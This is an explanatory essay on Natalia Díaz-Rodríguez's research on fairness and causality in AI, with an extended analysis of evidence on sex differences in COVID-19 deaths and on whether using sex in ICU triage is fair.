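# Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez on bias, fairness and causality in AI and data

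## Fairness as a requirement for trustworthy AI

Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez is a computer scientist who works on explainable and trustworthy artificial intelligence. The University of Granada's *Natalia Ana Díaz Rodríguez* page lists her as a Profesora Titular, a tenured associate professor. Her publications on the *Natalia Díaz Rodríguez* page of DaSCI, her data science institute, range from robot learning to credit scoring. Two of her co-authored works deal with bias: a 2023 survey of trustworthy AI, and a study of sex and gender in COVID-19 data, published as a preprint in 2021 and as a revised journal article in 2023. The COVID-19 study makes the more distinctive argument, that nobody can properly diagnose a bias, or reduce it, without asking what causes what.

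### Terms

Bias is a systematic error in the design, conduct or analysis of a study, or a systematic skew in a model's outputs. A telephone survey limited to landlines will miss many young people, and calling more landlines won't fix this. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for treating people differently. For example, a bank that knows an applicant's ethnicity may not use it to set the interest rate.

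Disparate treatment means that a decision about a person varies with a sensitive attribute, as when a bank lends to a man but turns away a woman with an otherwise identical file. Disparate impact means that outcomes fall disproportionately on one group, whatever rule produced them. A police force that requires a minimum height of 1.75 metres will reject far more women than men, although the rule doesn't mention sex. Demographic parity requires favourable decisions to be equally frequent in each group, so if the force accepts 20% of the men who apply, it must also accept 20% of the women.

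The other terms concern causes. A confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and drownings. A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. In the police example, height is a mediator because sex influences height and height determines who gets into the force. A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects, so the police example is drawn as sex → height → acceptance.

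Whether it is right to control for a variable depends on whether the variable is a confounder or a mediator. Temperature is a confounder in the ice cream example, so the link between ice cream and drowning disappears, as it should, when we compare only days of the same temperature. In the police example, height is a mediator, because the rule excludes women through their height. Comparing only men and women of the same height removes that route and makes the police force look perfectly even-handed. The statistical operation is the same in both examples, and only the causal graph shows that it is misleading in the second.

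### The seven requirements

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body advising the European Commission, presented guidelines for trustworthy AI, after a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), such AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and it should meet seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system.
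- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: this covers the protection of personal data and also the quality of the data and who may have access to it.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and they get explanations suited to them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible regardless of disability, and involve the people concerned throughout the system's life.
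- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, future generations included, and is sustainable.
- Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can assess the algorithms, data and design, and people have a way to seek redress.

In *Connecting the Dots in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues (2023) examine what each requirement on this list means, why it is needed and how engineers can meet it. One of the six authors, Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna, is a philosopher. They present the paper as a primer, and it is broad rather than deep. It also covers ethical principles, regulation and the philosophy of AI ethics, and fairness gets less than two of its thirty pages. Those pages mostly survey other people's results.

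Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors divide the fairness requirement into four parts: avoiding unfair bias, fostering diversity, accessibility, and involving stakeholders. They say all four serve to ensure that AI systems neither deceive people nor limit their freedom of choice without reason. This purpose is a slightly odd fit for fairness. If a biased model refuses a woman a loan, she loses an option, but nobody has deceived her, and the wrong is that she was treated worse than the man who got one. They explain better why the requirement is needed when they say that models inherit biases hidden in their data, and that the resulting decisions can marginalise vulnerable groups and deepen prejudice.

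Elsewhere in the paper, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues adopt the expert group's distinction between substantive and procedural fairness. Substantive fairness concerns how benefits and burdens are distributed. Procedural fairness concerns whether a person can contest a decision, which requires an identifiable decision-maker and an explainable process. Almost all the technical methods in the fairness section address substantive fairness; adjusting a data set, for example, does not give a refused applicant anyone to appeal to.

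Some of the advice is organisational, such as hiring people from diverse backgrounds and designing with users who have disabilities. Some concerns data collection, such as sampling randomly from varied sources and including minorities. One cited result, surprisingly, is that missing data can improve scores on fairness metrics.

### Three places to intervene

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues define an unfair algorithm as one whose decisions favour a particular group of people. Taken literally, a program that invites only women to cervical screening would be unfair, so the definition needs an account of which differences in treatment are legitimate. The paper instead turns to remedies, which it groups by when engineers intervene.

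Pre-processing methods, such as reweighing, change the data before training. Suppose a bank wants to train a model on 100 old loan files, 60 from men and 40 from women. Its loan officers approved 40 of the men (67%) and 10 of the women (25%), or half of all applicants. If sex and approval had been unrelated, they would have approved half of each group. Reweighing gives each file a weight equal to the number of files with the same sex and decision that would be expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

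| Kind of file | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, approved | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Man, refused | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Woman, approved | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Woman, refused | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |

In training, each approved woman now has a weight of 2 and each approved man a weight of 0.75. The weighted approval rate is 50% for both sexes, so sex and approval are no longer linked in the training data. The new model's decisions may still differ by sex if other columns, such as occupation, are correlated with sex.

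The calculation also doesn't use the reason for the gap. The weights are the same whether the officers were prejudiced or looked only at income, which was lower for the women, but many people would want a different correction in each case.

In-processing methods alter the learning algorithm. Training normally minimises prediction error, but an engineer can add a penalty so that it minimises error + λ × |approval rate of men − approval rate of women|, where λ sets the weight of the gap. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues cite a more elaborate version from Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), which trains two models against each other. One predicts the outcome, and the other, the adversary, predicts the sensitive attribute from the first model's output. The first model is trained to be accurate while making the sensitive attribute hard to predict. The result comes close to equality of odds, a fairness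 condition under which the model's rates of correct and false approvals are the same for each group.

Post-processing methods change a model's output without changing the data or the model, for instance by reassigning the predicted class in some cases. If the bank's model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and the bank approves those who score at least 60, it could lower the threshold for women to 52. This is easy to do and works even when nobody can retrain the model. It is also disparate treatment, since a woman who scores 55 would be approved and a man with the same score would be rejected. Whether the bank may use disparate treatment to correct disparate impact is a legal and ethical question.

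### Proxies, loops and fairwashing

Deleting a sensitive attribute from the data often does little to prevent discrimination, because other variables can stand in for it. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues point to these proxy variables and give the example of the zip code in predictive policing. Suppose two districts have 1,000 people each, and 800 residents of the first and 200 of the second belong to an ethnic minority. A lender that refuses everyone in the first district and accepts everyone in the second will, without ever considering ethnicity, refuse 80% of the minority and 20% of everyone else.

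An insurer may have a legitimate reason to use zip codes if one of the districts floods, so removing them as well is not always right. The correlation between zip code and ethnicity is the same for the insurer and the lender, so it does not show which of them has a good reason to use zip codes.

Following a survey by Mehrabi and colleagues, the paper also describes bias as a loop. Bias passes from data to algorithm (for example, through poor sampling), from algorithm to user (when a ranking makes popular items more popular) and from user back to data, because behaviour influenced by the system becomes part of the next training set. The paper takes a longer version of the loop from Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who studied bias on the web and described how users' self-selection can feed a second-order bias back into the algorithm.

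Suppose two police districts have the same amount of crime, but older records lead a model to send 60% of patrols to one of them. Officers record offences where they patrol, so about 60% of new records come from that district. The next model, trained on those records, sends 60% of patrols there again. Nothing in the data will correct this, and a bigger data set only makes the wrong split look better supported.

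Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also warn about fairwashing, which means using a chosen explanation and a fairness metric to create the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Suppose a bank's opaque model refuses women more often than men. Many simple sets of rules would reproduce most of its decisions, and some of them would show almost no gap between women and men. The bank could then publish one of these as "the explanation". Aïvodji and colleagues, who coined the term in 2019, built an algorithm named LaundryML that searches for such misleading explanations, and Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues recommend this line of work to help audit unfair opaque models. Auditors need access to the model's actual decisions, because an explanation can score well on fairness even when the model is unfair.

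### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe it as widely acknowledged that developers can make a model fairer by giving up some accuracy. As a counterexample, they point out that removing the influence of spurious features can improve a model's performance. A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection to it. For example, a network that reads chest X-rays might treat a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image as a sign of disease because that hospital treats sicker patients.

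The paper does not reconcile the two claims, but they are compatible. A fairness constraint shrinks the set of models that training can choose from. The best model in the smaller set cannot beat the best in the larger one on the same data, but it can on different data. For example, at a hospital that uses a different stamp, the version of the X-ray network that ignored stamps will probably do better.

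The loan files also show a problem with "accuracy", which there means agreement with the old loan officers. A model that copied them perfectly would score 100% while approving 67% of men and 25% of women. Any model with demographic parity would have to disagree with them on at least about 17 of the 100 files. Approving 17 more women would achieve parity but lower the score to 83%. Whether that is a real loss depends on whether the officers were right to reject those women. *Policy Advice and Best Practices on Bias and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence* (Alvarez, Bringas-Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2024) calls the "ground truth" a myth in a structurally unequal society. That seems too strong for cases like whether a tumour was malignant, but it is a fair warning about records of human judgement.

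### The AI Act's rules on bias

The EU's AI Act was still a draft when the paper came out. It entered into force in August 2024, and its rules on bias in data are in Article 10. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The patrol loop is an example of such influence. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases, and their data must be sufficiently representative.

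These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, as of December 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

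A company cannot check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to that group, but data protection law restricts the use of such data. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), addresses this problem in a new Article 4a. It lets companies process the data as an exception, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and no other data, including synthetic data, would do. They must delete the data afterwards.

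### Two sentences on causality

Article 10 prescribes no method for finding bias, so a company could try to comply by comparing rates between groups. Discrimination law often requires more. Alvarez and colleagues point out that a claimant has to show that the decision was made *because of* the protected attribute, and that AI models often lack the causal knowledge needed to prove this. They also criticise the habit of reducing fairness to optimising a metric.

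Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues give causality only two sentences at the end of their fairness section, despite its importance. They mention causal fairness, which requires a causal graph, and counterfactual fairness, which is usually defined as requiring that the decision would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different. They add that causality can help debug bias mitigation and explain models, and that causal mediation analysis can help uncover disparate impact by estimating how much different explanatory variables contribute.

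In the loan files, the gap between men and women is 42 percentage points. Suppose an analyst, using a graph in which sex influences income and income influences approval, estimates that the bank would have approved half of the women if their incomes had matched the men's. Then income accounts for 25 points of the gap, and something else, possibly prejudice, accounts for the other 17. Reweighing could not separate these two parts. However, the estimate depends on the graph being correct, and it does not settle whether income is a resolving variable, meaning one whose influence people accept as non-discriminatory even though the sensitive attribute affects it.

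The survey cites Mehrabi and colleagues and a book by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2019), for the different notions of fairness, including causal ones. It supports its general point about the use of causality in debugging and explanation with *The Book of Why* (2018), a popular introduction to causal reasoning by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. Its most specific claim about causality, which concerns mediation analysis, rests on a single study, the 2023 journal article on COVID-19 epidemiological records. Díaz-Rodríguez is the first author of that article and the only person who worked on both papers.

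## Men, women and COVID-19 deaths: what the data showed

Early in the pandemic, men seemed more likely than women to die of COVID-19. In early Chinese data, the case fatality rate (deaths divided by confirmed cases) was 2.8% for men and 1.7% for women. In *Questioning causality on sex, gender and COVID-19* (2021), Díaz-Rodríguez, Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues asked whether sex caused this difference.

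Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors distinguish sex, a set of biological attributes, from gender, a social and psychological category. If more men die because testosterone weakens their immune response, the cause is sex, but if it is because they smoke more, or go out to work while women stay at home, the cause is largely gender. Health statistics usually record both in a single column, marked male or female, so we can't tell from a gap in the statistics which one caused it. The difference matters to individuals, because a man who has never smoked does not share a risk that comes from smoking.

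### From preprint to article

Díaz-Rodríguez posted the preprint, written with six co-authors from French research institutes, a computing school, a bank and an immunotherapy company, on 29 April 2021. The preprint combines a literature review, an analysis of 61 countries, three hypothetical scenarios about treatment and a catalogue of biases. A revised version, with Sami Zhioua as an eighth author, appeared in *Information Processing and Management* in 2023 under a new title, *Gender and sex bias in COVID-19 epidemiological data*. In it, Díaz-Rodríguez, Binkyte and colleagues promise an explanation "through the lens of causality".

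In the 2021 abstract, the group stressed a "lack of statistical significance" in the available data, but in the 2023 abstract they wrote that many studies report a "clear correlation" between being male and severe COVID-19. The 2021 abstract mentions only confounding factors, while the 2023 one has "confounding and mediating factors". That is an improvement, because smoking doesn't affect a person's sex and so cannot be a common cause of sex and death. If men die more because they smoke more, smoking is a mediator. The later abstract also gives more attention to prediction models and the allocation of intensive-care beds, and it mentions neither the 61 countries nor the catalogue. The country analysis described here comes from the preprint.

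The preprint explicitly limits its scope to bias in clinical and observational research, "not necessarily bias in machine learning and artificial intelligence". It presents this work as a preliminary step, since bias in health data can pass into models later trained on that data.

### Sixty-one countries

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues took counts of cases and deaths by sex from Global Health 50/50, a project at University College London, and smoking rates from the public database Our World in Data. The Global Health 50/50 tracker covered 183 countries on 5 January 2021, the date of the analysis, but only 61 countries had figures for cases, deaths and smoking. For each of the 61, they divided male cases by female cases and male deaths by female deaths, then sorted the countries by whether each ratio was above or below 1.

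| | More deaths among men | More deaths among women |
|---|---|---|
| **More cases among men** | 35 countries | 1 country (Vietnam) |
| **More cases among women** | 19 countries | 6 countries |

Vietnam had a case ratio of 1.02 and a death ratio of 0.59. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that women in the garment industry may have lost their jobs, and with them their healthcare, or may have been vulnerable because of respiratory diseases linked to cotton work, though they say this needs more research. But Vietnam had recorded only about 35 COVID-19 deaths by then, and 13 men and 22 women would give a ratio of 0.59. Tossing a fair coin 35 times gives a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so the low death ratio may be due to chance.

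The smoking comparison initially looks more promising. In most of the 19 countries with more female cases but more male deaths, men smoked far more than women, especially in Tunisia, Albania and Kyrgyzstan. The logarithm of the male-to-female smoking ratio was at most 0.2 in the six countries where women had both more cases and more deaths, compared with 0.04 to 1.65 in the 35 where men had more of both. These are probably base-10 logarithms, which would mean that smoking was at most 1.6 times as common among men as among women in the six countries, and 1.1 to 45 times as common in the 35.

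This is still a comparison of whole countries. Nobody checked whether the men who died were smokers, and the figures would look the same if none of them had been. Countries where few women smoke may also have younger populations, or fewer women in paid work. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues write that "there is no firm conclusion that can be drawn" about smoking, sex and COVID-19, and I see no way to draw a firmer one from these data.

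### What the grouping leaves out

The sorting also doesn't measure who is likelier to die once infected. For that we need the case fatality rates, and a little algebra gives their ratio:

male rate ÷ female rate = (male deaths ÷ female deaths) ÷ (male cases ÷ female cases)

Suppose a country has a male-to-female ratio of 1.5 for confirmed cases and 1.2 for deaths. It belongs with the 35 countries where men have more of both. Because 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8, a man with a confirmed infection there is 20% less likely to die than a woman with one. More men die only because more men have confirmed infections, so the death ratio alone is not evidence that men are more vulnerable.

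The grouping shows which sex had the higher case fatality rate only when one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1. Of the 20 countries where this was the case, men had the higher rate in all but Vietnam, which had about 35 deaths. This limited evidence supports the "supposed male vulnerability" that the preprint questions. For the other 41 countries, the group had both ratios and could have compared the rates by dividing one ratio by the other.

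Even then, they would have needed to adjust for age. COVID-19 was far deadlier for the old, and women outnumber men among the very old. Here is an invented country where men are worse off at every age:

| Age | Men infected | Men who died | Women infected | Women who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 9,000 | 45 (0.5%) |
| 80 and over | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 3,000 | 600 (20%) |
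| All | 10,000 | 390 (3.9%) | 12,000 | 645 (5.4%) |

Women have more cases, more deaths and a higher overall fatality rate, but only because more of them are over 80. The preprint's method would add this country to the six where women seem to fare worse. Judging by the order of the preprint's country list, those six are Australia, Belgium, Canada, Estonia, Finland and Slovenia, all of which have many elderly women.

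Green, Nitzan and colleagues (2021), in *Sex differences in the case-fatality rates for COVID-19*, compared case-fatality rates by age group in Canada, Denmark, England, Israel, Italy, Mexico and Spain, and found them consistently higher in males at all ages. An overall figure can hide differences between age groups. In South Africa, according to *Covid-19 demography in France and South Africa*, male and female death rates were almost equal overall, with a ratio of 0.98, but men died at 1.42 times the female rate between ages 60 and 79, and at 0.84 times the female rate between 20 and 39.

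### Chance and cause

A table in the preprint's literature review lists eight publications that report greater male vulnerability. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues write in the caption that none of them shows a statistically significant difference, meaning one too large to attribute to chance, but the table marks two of the eight as significant.

One of the two, *Male sex identified by global COVID-19 meta-analysis as a risk factor* (Peckham, de Gruijter and colleagues, 2020), is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of others. It covered 3,111,714 cases from 46 countries and 44 US states. Half of the cases were male, but compared with women, men had 2.84 times the odds of admission to intensive care and 1.39 times the odds of death. If 10 of every 100 women with COVID-19 died, an odds ratio of 1.39 would mean that about 13 of every 100 men did. The 95% confidence interval for death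 ran from 1.31 to 1.47. Chance alone would almost never produce such a result, so the caption is wrong.

The preprint also cites Peckham and colleagues as if they had found only "anecdotal evidence" of a worldwide gap. That phrase comes from the opening line of their abstract, which describes what people knew before their analysis.

Small studies often miss a gap of this size, so counting non-significant studies is a poor way to judge it. *Heterogeneity and Risk of Bias in Studies Examining Risk Factors*, a later review, covers 272 studies that compared men's and women's odds of death. The odds were similar in 159 of them, and only three found lower odds for men. The pooled odds ratio across all 272 was 1.33.

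The caption makes a second claim, that these publications lack the data to establish a cause, and here the preprint is on much firmer ground. Peckham and colleagues had no information on individual patients' ages or illnesses. They nevertheless argued that such a widespread gap points to "a true biological difference" in the response to the virus. I don't find this persuasive, since men also smoke more than women in most of the world, and nobody takes that as proof of a biological cause. (Smoking itself may not be the answer either: they noted that it had not emerged as a clear risk factor for severe COVID-19.)

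Some studies adjusted for age and illness. *Sex differences in COVID-19 mortality in the Netherlands* (Niessen, Teirlinck and colleagues, 2022) used surveillance data up to the end of May 2020, excluding healthcare workers. Men's odds of death were 1.33 times women's, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for age and other diseases. So age and recorded illness don't explain the whole gap, and unrecorded differences in how men and women live could contribute to it.

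### A gap that changed over time

In *Temporal trends of sex differences for COVID-19 infection, hospitalisation, severe disease*, Pijls, Jolani and colleagues (2022) pooled 229 studies with more than 10 million patients, all recruited before late August 2020. Men had 1.14 times women's risk of a confirmed infection and, once infected, 1.33 times the risk of being hospitalised. Among hospital patients, men had 1.41 times the risk of intensive care and 1.35 times the risk of death.

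The last figure may be somewhat too high. Studies that find a difference are easier to publish, and when Pijls and colleagues corrected for signs of this, the relative risk of death fell to 1.20. The risk also varied a lot between studies, and they estimated that a new study in a comparable setting could find anything from 0.90 to 2.03. They warn that they did not adjust any of their figures for other factors, so sex "may not be the causal factor". They still attribute the gap among hospital patients to biology, arguing that outcomes in hospital depend less on society. That goes too far, since decades of smoking, work and poverty still affect how patients fare in hospital.

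In *How Cumulative Statistics Can Mislead*, Danielsen, Boulicault and colleagues (2022) tracked the gap between men's and women's COVID-19 deaths in New York State. Between March 2020 and August 2021, 5,068 more men than women died of the disease, and 72.7% of that difference arose in the first seven weeks. If biology alone explained the gap, we would expect it to stay fairly stable. The table gives men's and women's death rates per 100,000 person-years, with the ratios calculated from them in the last column.

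| Period | Men | Women | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March to 4 May 2020 | 862 | 551 | 311 | 1.56 |
| 5 May to 7 December 2020 | 72 | 66 | 6 | 1.09 |
| 8 December 2020 to 9 May 2021 | 206 | 167 | 39 | 1.24 |
| 10 May to 28 August 2021 | 23 | 19 | 5 | 1.25 |

Danielsen and colleagues emphasise the differences between male and female death rates, which shrank enormously, largely because fewer people of either sex were dying. The ratios of male to female death rates changed less dramatically, falling steeply after the first wave and then partly recovering. Male biology did not change in May 2020, so something else must have altered the gap. The state had closed businesses and required masks, which may have protected men more than women if men's work or habits had exposed them more. The ages of the people who caught the virus may also have changed, and the data do not allow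 an adjustment for age.

The choice between differences and ratios is also central to a more recent study, *Sex differences in excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Doniec, Schöley and colleagues, 2026). It compared deaths from all causes in 34 high-income countries with the number expected from the trends of 2013 to 2019, because countries tested for COVID-19 and recorded it in different ways. Before vaccines, men had significantly more extra deaths per head than women in 81 of 136 combinations of country and age group (60%). In the last phase, from May 2022 to July 2023, they did in only 31 (23%).

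But men also die at higher rates than women in normal times. Suppose 200 of every 100,000 men of a certain age die in an ordinary year, and 100 of every 100,000 women. If a pandemic raises both rates by 20%, it kills 40 more men and 20 more women per 100,000, although the risk has risen by the same proportion for both. When Doniec and colleagues measured percentage increases instead, men were significantly worse off in just 38 of the 136 combinations (28%) before vaccines, and women were significantly worse off in some later cases.

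I wouldn't conclude that the male disadvantage was only the usual one. A non-significant result in a small country is weak evidence of equality, and the study's youngest adult group spans ages 15 to 64. *An international comparison of age and sex dependency of COVID-19 deaths* covers deaths attributed to the virus in 16 countries in 2020. At age 65, men's risk of dying of COVID-19 was typically about 2.2 times women's, compared with about 1.6 times for death from any cause. If the virus had merely scaled up everyone's usual risk, the two ratios would be equal. The ratio was larger for COVID-19 in every country except Ukraine.

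### Biological, social and unsettled

There is a reasonable case that biology contributed to the sex difference in deaths. Women tend to have stronger immune responses than men, and in experiments with the related virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak, male mice died more often than females. Removing the females' ovaries raised their mortality, which suggests that oestrogen protected them. Behaviours such as smoking and commuting can't explain the difference in mice, but mice are often a poor guide to human disease.

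The specific biological mechanisms proposed have fared poorly when tested in people. In *Understanding sex and gender disparities in COVID-19 mortality*, Lemarchand, Pape and Schwarz (2025) review the genetic, hormonal and immune explanations and judge the evidence inconclusive. Researchers launched more than a dozen randomised trials of hormone-related treatments and other drugs, but many stopped early or gave mixed results. One of the clearer genetic findings concerns TLR7, an immune gene on the X chromosome. Damaging variants were found in at least 1% of men under 60 with severe COVID-19, but they can't account for a worldwide gap in deaths between men and women.

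Social causes are clearest in who caught the virus. In *Why gender and sex matter in infectious disease modelling*, Auderset, Riou and colleagues (2025) describe how work and care shaped exposure. Women had more of their daily contacts at home, while men had more of theirs at work. Women also followed precautions more closely. Some of these influences had opposite effects. For example, nursing exposed many women to infection, but women were also more likely to work from home.

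Social conditions probably also affected the size of the gap in deaths. Lemarchand and colleagues cite Swiss research that found the widest gap in the poorest areas, and a US study in which the difference between Black and White women was up to 3.8 times as large as that between White women and White men. They conclude that biology does not adequately explain the gap. I agree, but this variation doesn't rule biology out, because the same biological weakness would cause more deaths wherever men were already more exposed or in worse health. Heart disease and diabetes are hard to classify as biological or social factors, since both hormones and habits contribute to them.

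It is still unclear how much of the gap is biological, and some of the data reflect doctors' decisions as well as patients' health. Auderset and colleagues report that, worldwide, men were admitted to intensive care at 1.91 times women's rate but died at 1.28 times women's rate. Men may have been more severely ill, or hospitals may have been slower to admit women, many of whom lived in nursing homes that treated residents on site. In Spain's first wave, women's odds of admission to intensive care were 0.37 times men's, even after adjustment.

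## When is it discriminatory to use sex in treatment decisions?

When beds ran short during the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors had to rank patients before researchers had settled why more men were dying, and nearly every record included the patient's sex. In the abstract of their 2023 article, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that non-causal models can motivate discriminatory policies, such as the biased allocation of intensive-care beds. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reviews 12 well-cited papers on predicting hospitalisation or death from COVID-19 in the general population. Ten of the models included sex, and none of the papers mentioned fairness metrics.

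The argument behind the warning runs as follows:

1. The same gap between men and women can arise from different causes.
2. Whether it is fair to give one sex priority depends on which cause is at work.
3. The gap alone does not show which cause it is.
4. So nobody can judge such a rule without causal knowledge.

The second premise is the most contestable. In the 2021 preprint, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues support it with three hypothetical scenarios.

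### Three explanations for one gap

In each scenario, hospital records show more severe cases among men, and doctors know nothing about the patients except their sex. The hospital therefore gives men priority for scarce resources, such as closer monitoring or a longer stay. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the preprint.

The first scenario is a traditional society where men go out to work and women mostly stay at home. Suppose 200 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women catch the virus, and a tenth of those infected in each group fall severely ill. The hospital sees 20 men and 10 women, so men make up two thirds of the severe cases, but an infected woman is as likely to fall severely ill as an infected man. Giving men priority would put every woman further back in the queue for no medical reason.

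Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues add that recording each patient's exposure would not justify the priority, because exposure affects the chance of infection and not the chance of dying once ill. Exposure could justify giving free masks to people who go out to work. Men would get more masks, but women who go out to work would get them too. Vaccines also work before infection, so they belong with masks, but the preprint lists them with longer hospital stays as a priority treatment. Whether a priority is justified can therefore depend on the treatment, even when the cause of the gap is the same.

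In the second scenario, men smoke more. Suppose 40% of men and 10% of women smoke, and the risk of severe illness is 20% for smokers and 5% for everyone else. Among 1,000 infected men and 1,000 infected women, this gives:

| Patients | Number | Risk | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who smoke | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Men who don't smoke | 600 | 5% | 30 |
| Women who smoke | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Women who don't smoke | 900 | 5% | 45 |

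The average risk is 11% for men and 6.5% for women, but a men-first rule puts 600 men with a 5% risk ahead of 100 women with a 20% risk. If the hospital can monitor 500 patients, picking men at random will catch about 55 of the 175 severe cases, while picking the smokers will catch about 100. Men would still get 400 of the 500 places, but Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues consider this disparity resolved because it reflects smoking, which affects how ill people get.

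*Sex and Gender Multidimensionality in Epidemiologic Research* (Bauer, 2022) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration introduced different doses of the sleeping drug zolpidem for men and women after women suffered more adverse events. The difference in adverse events turned out to come mainly from body weight, so dosing by sex risks giving too much to small men and too little to large women.

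In the third scenario, female hormones protect against severe illness and male hormones make it more likely. If 100 men and 100 women catch the virus, and 20% of the men and 10% of the women fall severely ill, the hospital again sees 20 men and 10 women. Its records are the same as in the exposure scenario, but now every man is in more danger. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues say it is fair to give men priority in this case, provided experts agree that the hormonal effect is consistent across all members of each sex.

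That condition is hard to meet. Oestrogen falls sharply at menopause, and most people who died of COVID-19 were older than that. The preprint's literature review also includes a study of men in a respiratory intensive care unit, in which *lower* testosterone was associated with deterioration or death. If hormonal risk varies this much within each sex, the third scenario begins to resemble the second.

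### Resolving variables

The preprint's idea of a resolving variable, one that may legitimately pass on the influence of a sensitive attribute, comes from *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017). The paper's example is graduate admissions in the 1970s at Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap disappeared within departments, because women had applied more often to the competitive ones. Choice of department is a resolving variable if one accepts it as a legitimate reason for the gap.

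A decision meets the condition called "no unresolved discrimination" if every directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forwards) from the sensitive attribute to the decision in the graph passes through a resolving variable. Data cannot show that a variable is resolving. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which contains a version of the same work, says that marking variables as resolving means making "deliberate judgment calls".

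If a hospital knows only a patient's sex and puts men first, it creates the direct path sex → priority. Strictly speaking, this rule fails the condition in all three scenarios, including the hormonal one. Recording the underlying variable would help in the smoking and hormonal scenarios, because the paths sex → smoking → priority and sex → hormones → priority are acceptable if smoking and hormones are resolving variables. Exposure could resolve a difference in who gets masks, but it is no reason to treat one infected patient before another.

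Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues judge hormones differently because they treat hormones and sex as equivalent in that scenario. If every man has the same high risk and every woman the same low risk, ranking patients by hormones gives the same order as ranking them by sex. This is a reasonable defence of the rule, but it adds to the condition that Kilbertus and colleagues defined.

### Does a causal link make a rule fair?

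The preprint's general test is that using sex is fair if the underlying variable has a causal link with both gender and vulnerability. In its diagrams, a solid arrow for causation connects sex to hormones, but only a dashed line for association connects sex and smoking. The verdict on smoking depends on this difference, which is doubtful because Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues themselves attribute the smoking gap to gender roles. If gender roles lead more men to smoke, the link is causal, and the men-first rule would pass the test even though women who smoke would lose out exactly as before. The preprint makes this harder to notice by calling smoking, exposure and hormones confounders, when all three are mediators.

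A better explanation for the different verdicts is that smoking varies within each sex, while the hormonal effect is assumed not to. If all men smoked and no women did, the men-first rule would select exactly the smokers. Statistics can show how much a variable varies within each sex, but causal knowledge is still needed to establish that smoking makes the disease worse and that commuting does not. The second premise therefore holds in a narrower form, in which the main questions are what causes severe illness and how closely sex correlates with those causes.

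The reason men and women differ can still matter. Suppose doctors refer women to hospital later than men, so women arrive sicker and are less likely to survive intensive care. The delay is causally linked to both gender and vulnerability, so it passes the preprint's test. But if a hospital reserved its beds for the patients most likely to survive, it would be penalising women for earlier bad treatment, and few people would accept the delay as a resolving variable.

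The verdict on hormones is also hard to reconcile with the legal standard in the preprint. Citing the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Directive 2004/113 on equal treatment in goods and services, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues define a fair decision as one in which nobody receives less favourable treatment because of a sensitive attribute. A woman who waits longer because she is a woman is treated less favourably. The directive's preamble contains an exception that the preprint's summary omits. Differences in healthcare are not discrimination if they result from physical differences between men and women, because the two are then not in comparable situations. This exception could cover hormones, but it would be hard to apply to smoking.

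### Danger, prognosis and benefit

The three scenarios assume that the patients in most danger should come first. Intensive-care triage often gives these patients lower priority. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020) argue in *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* that a hospital that wants to save as many lives as possible should predict benefit, the difference between a patient's chances of survival with and without the ventilator. Because benefit is hard to predict, doctors use prognosis as a substitute and tend to withhold scarce care from patients who will probably die anyway.

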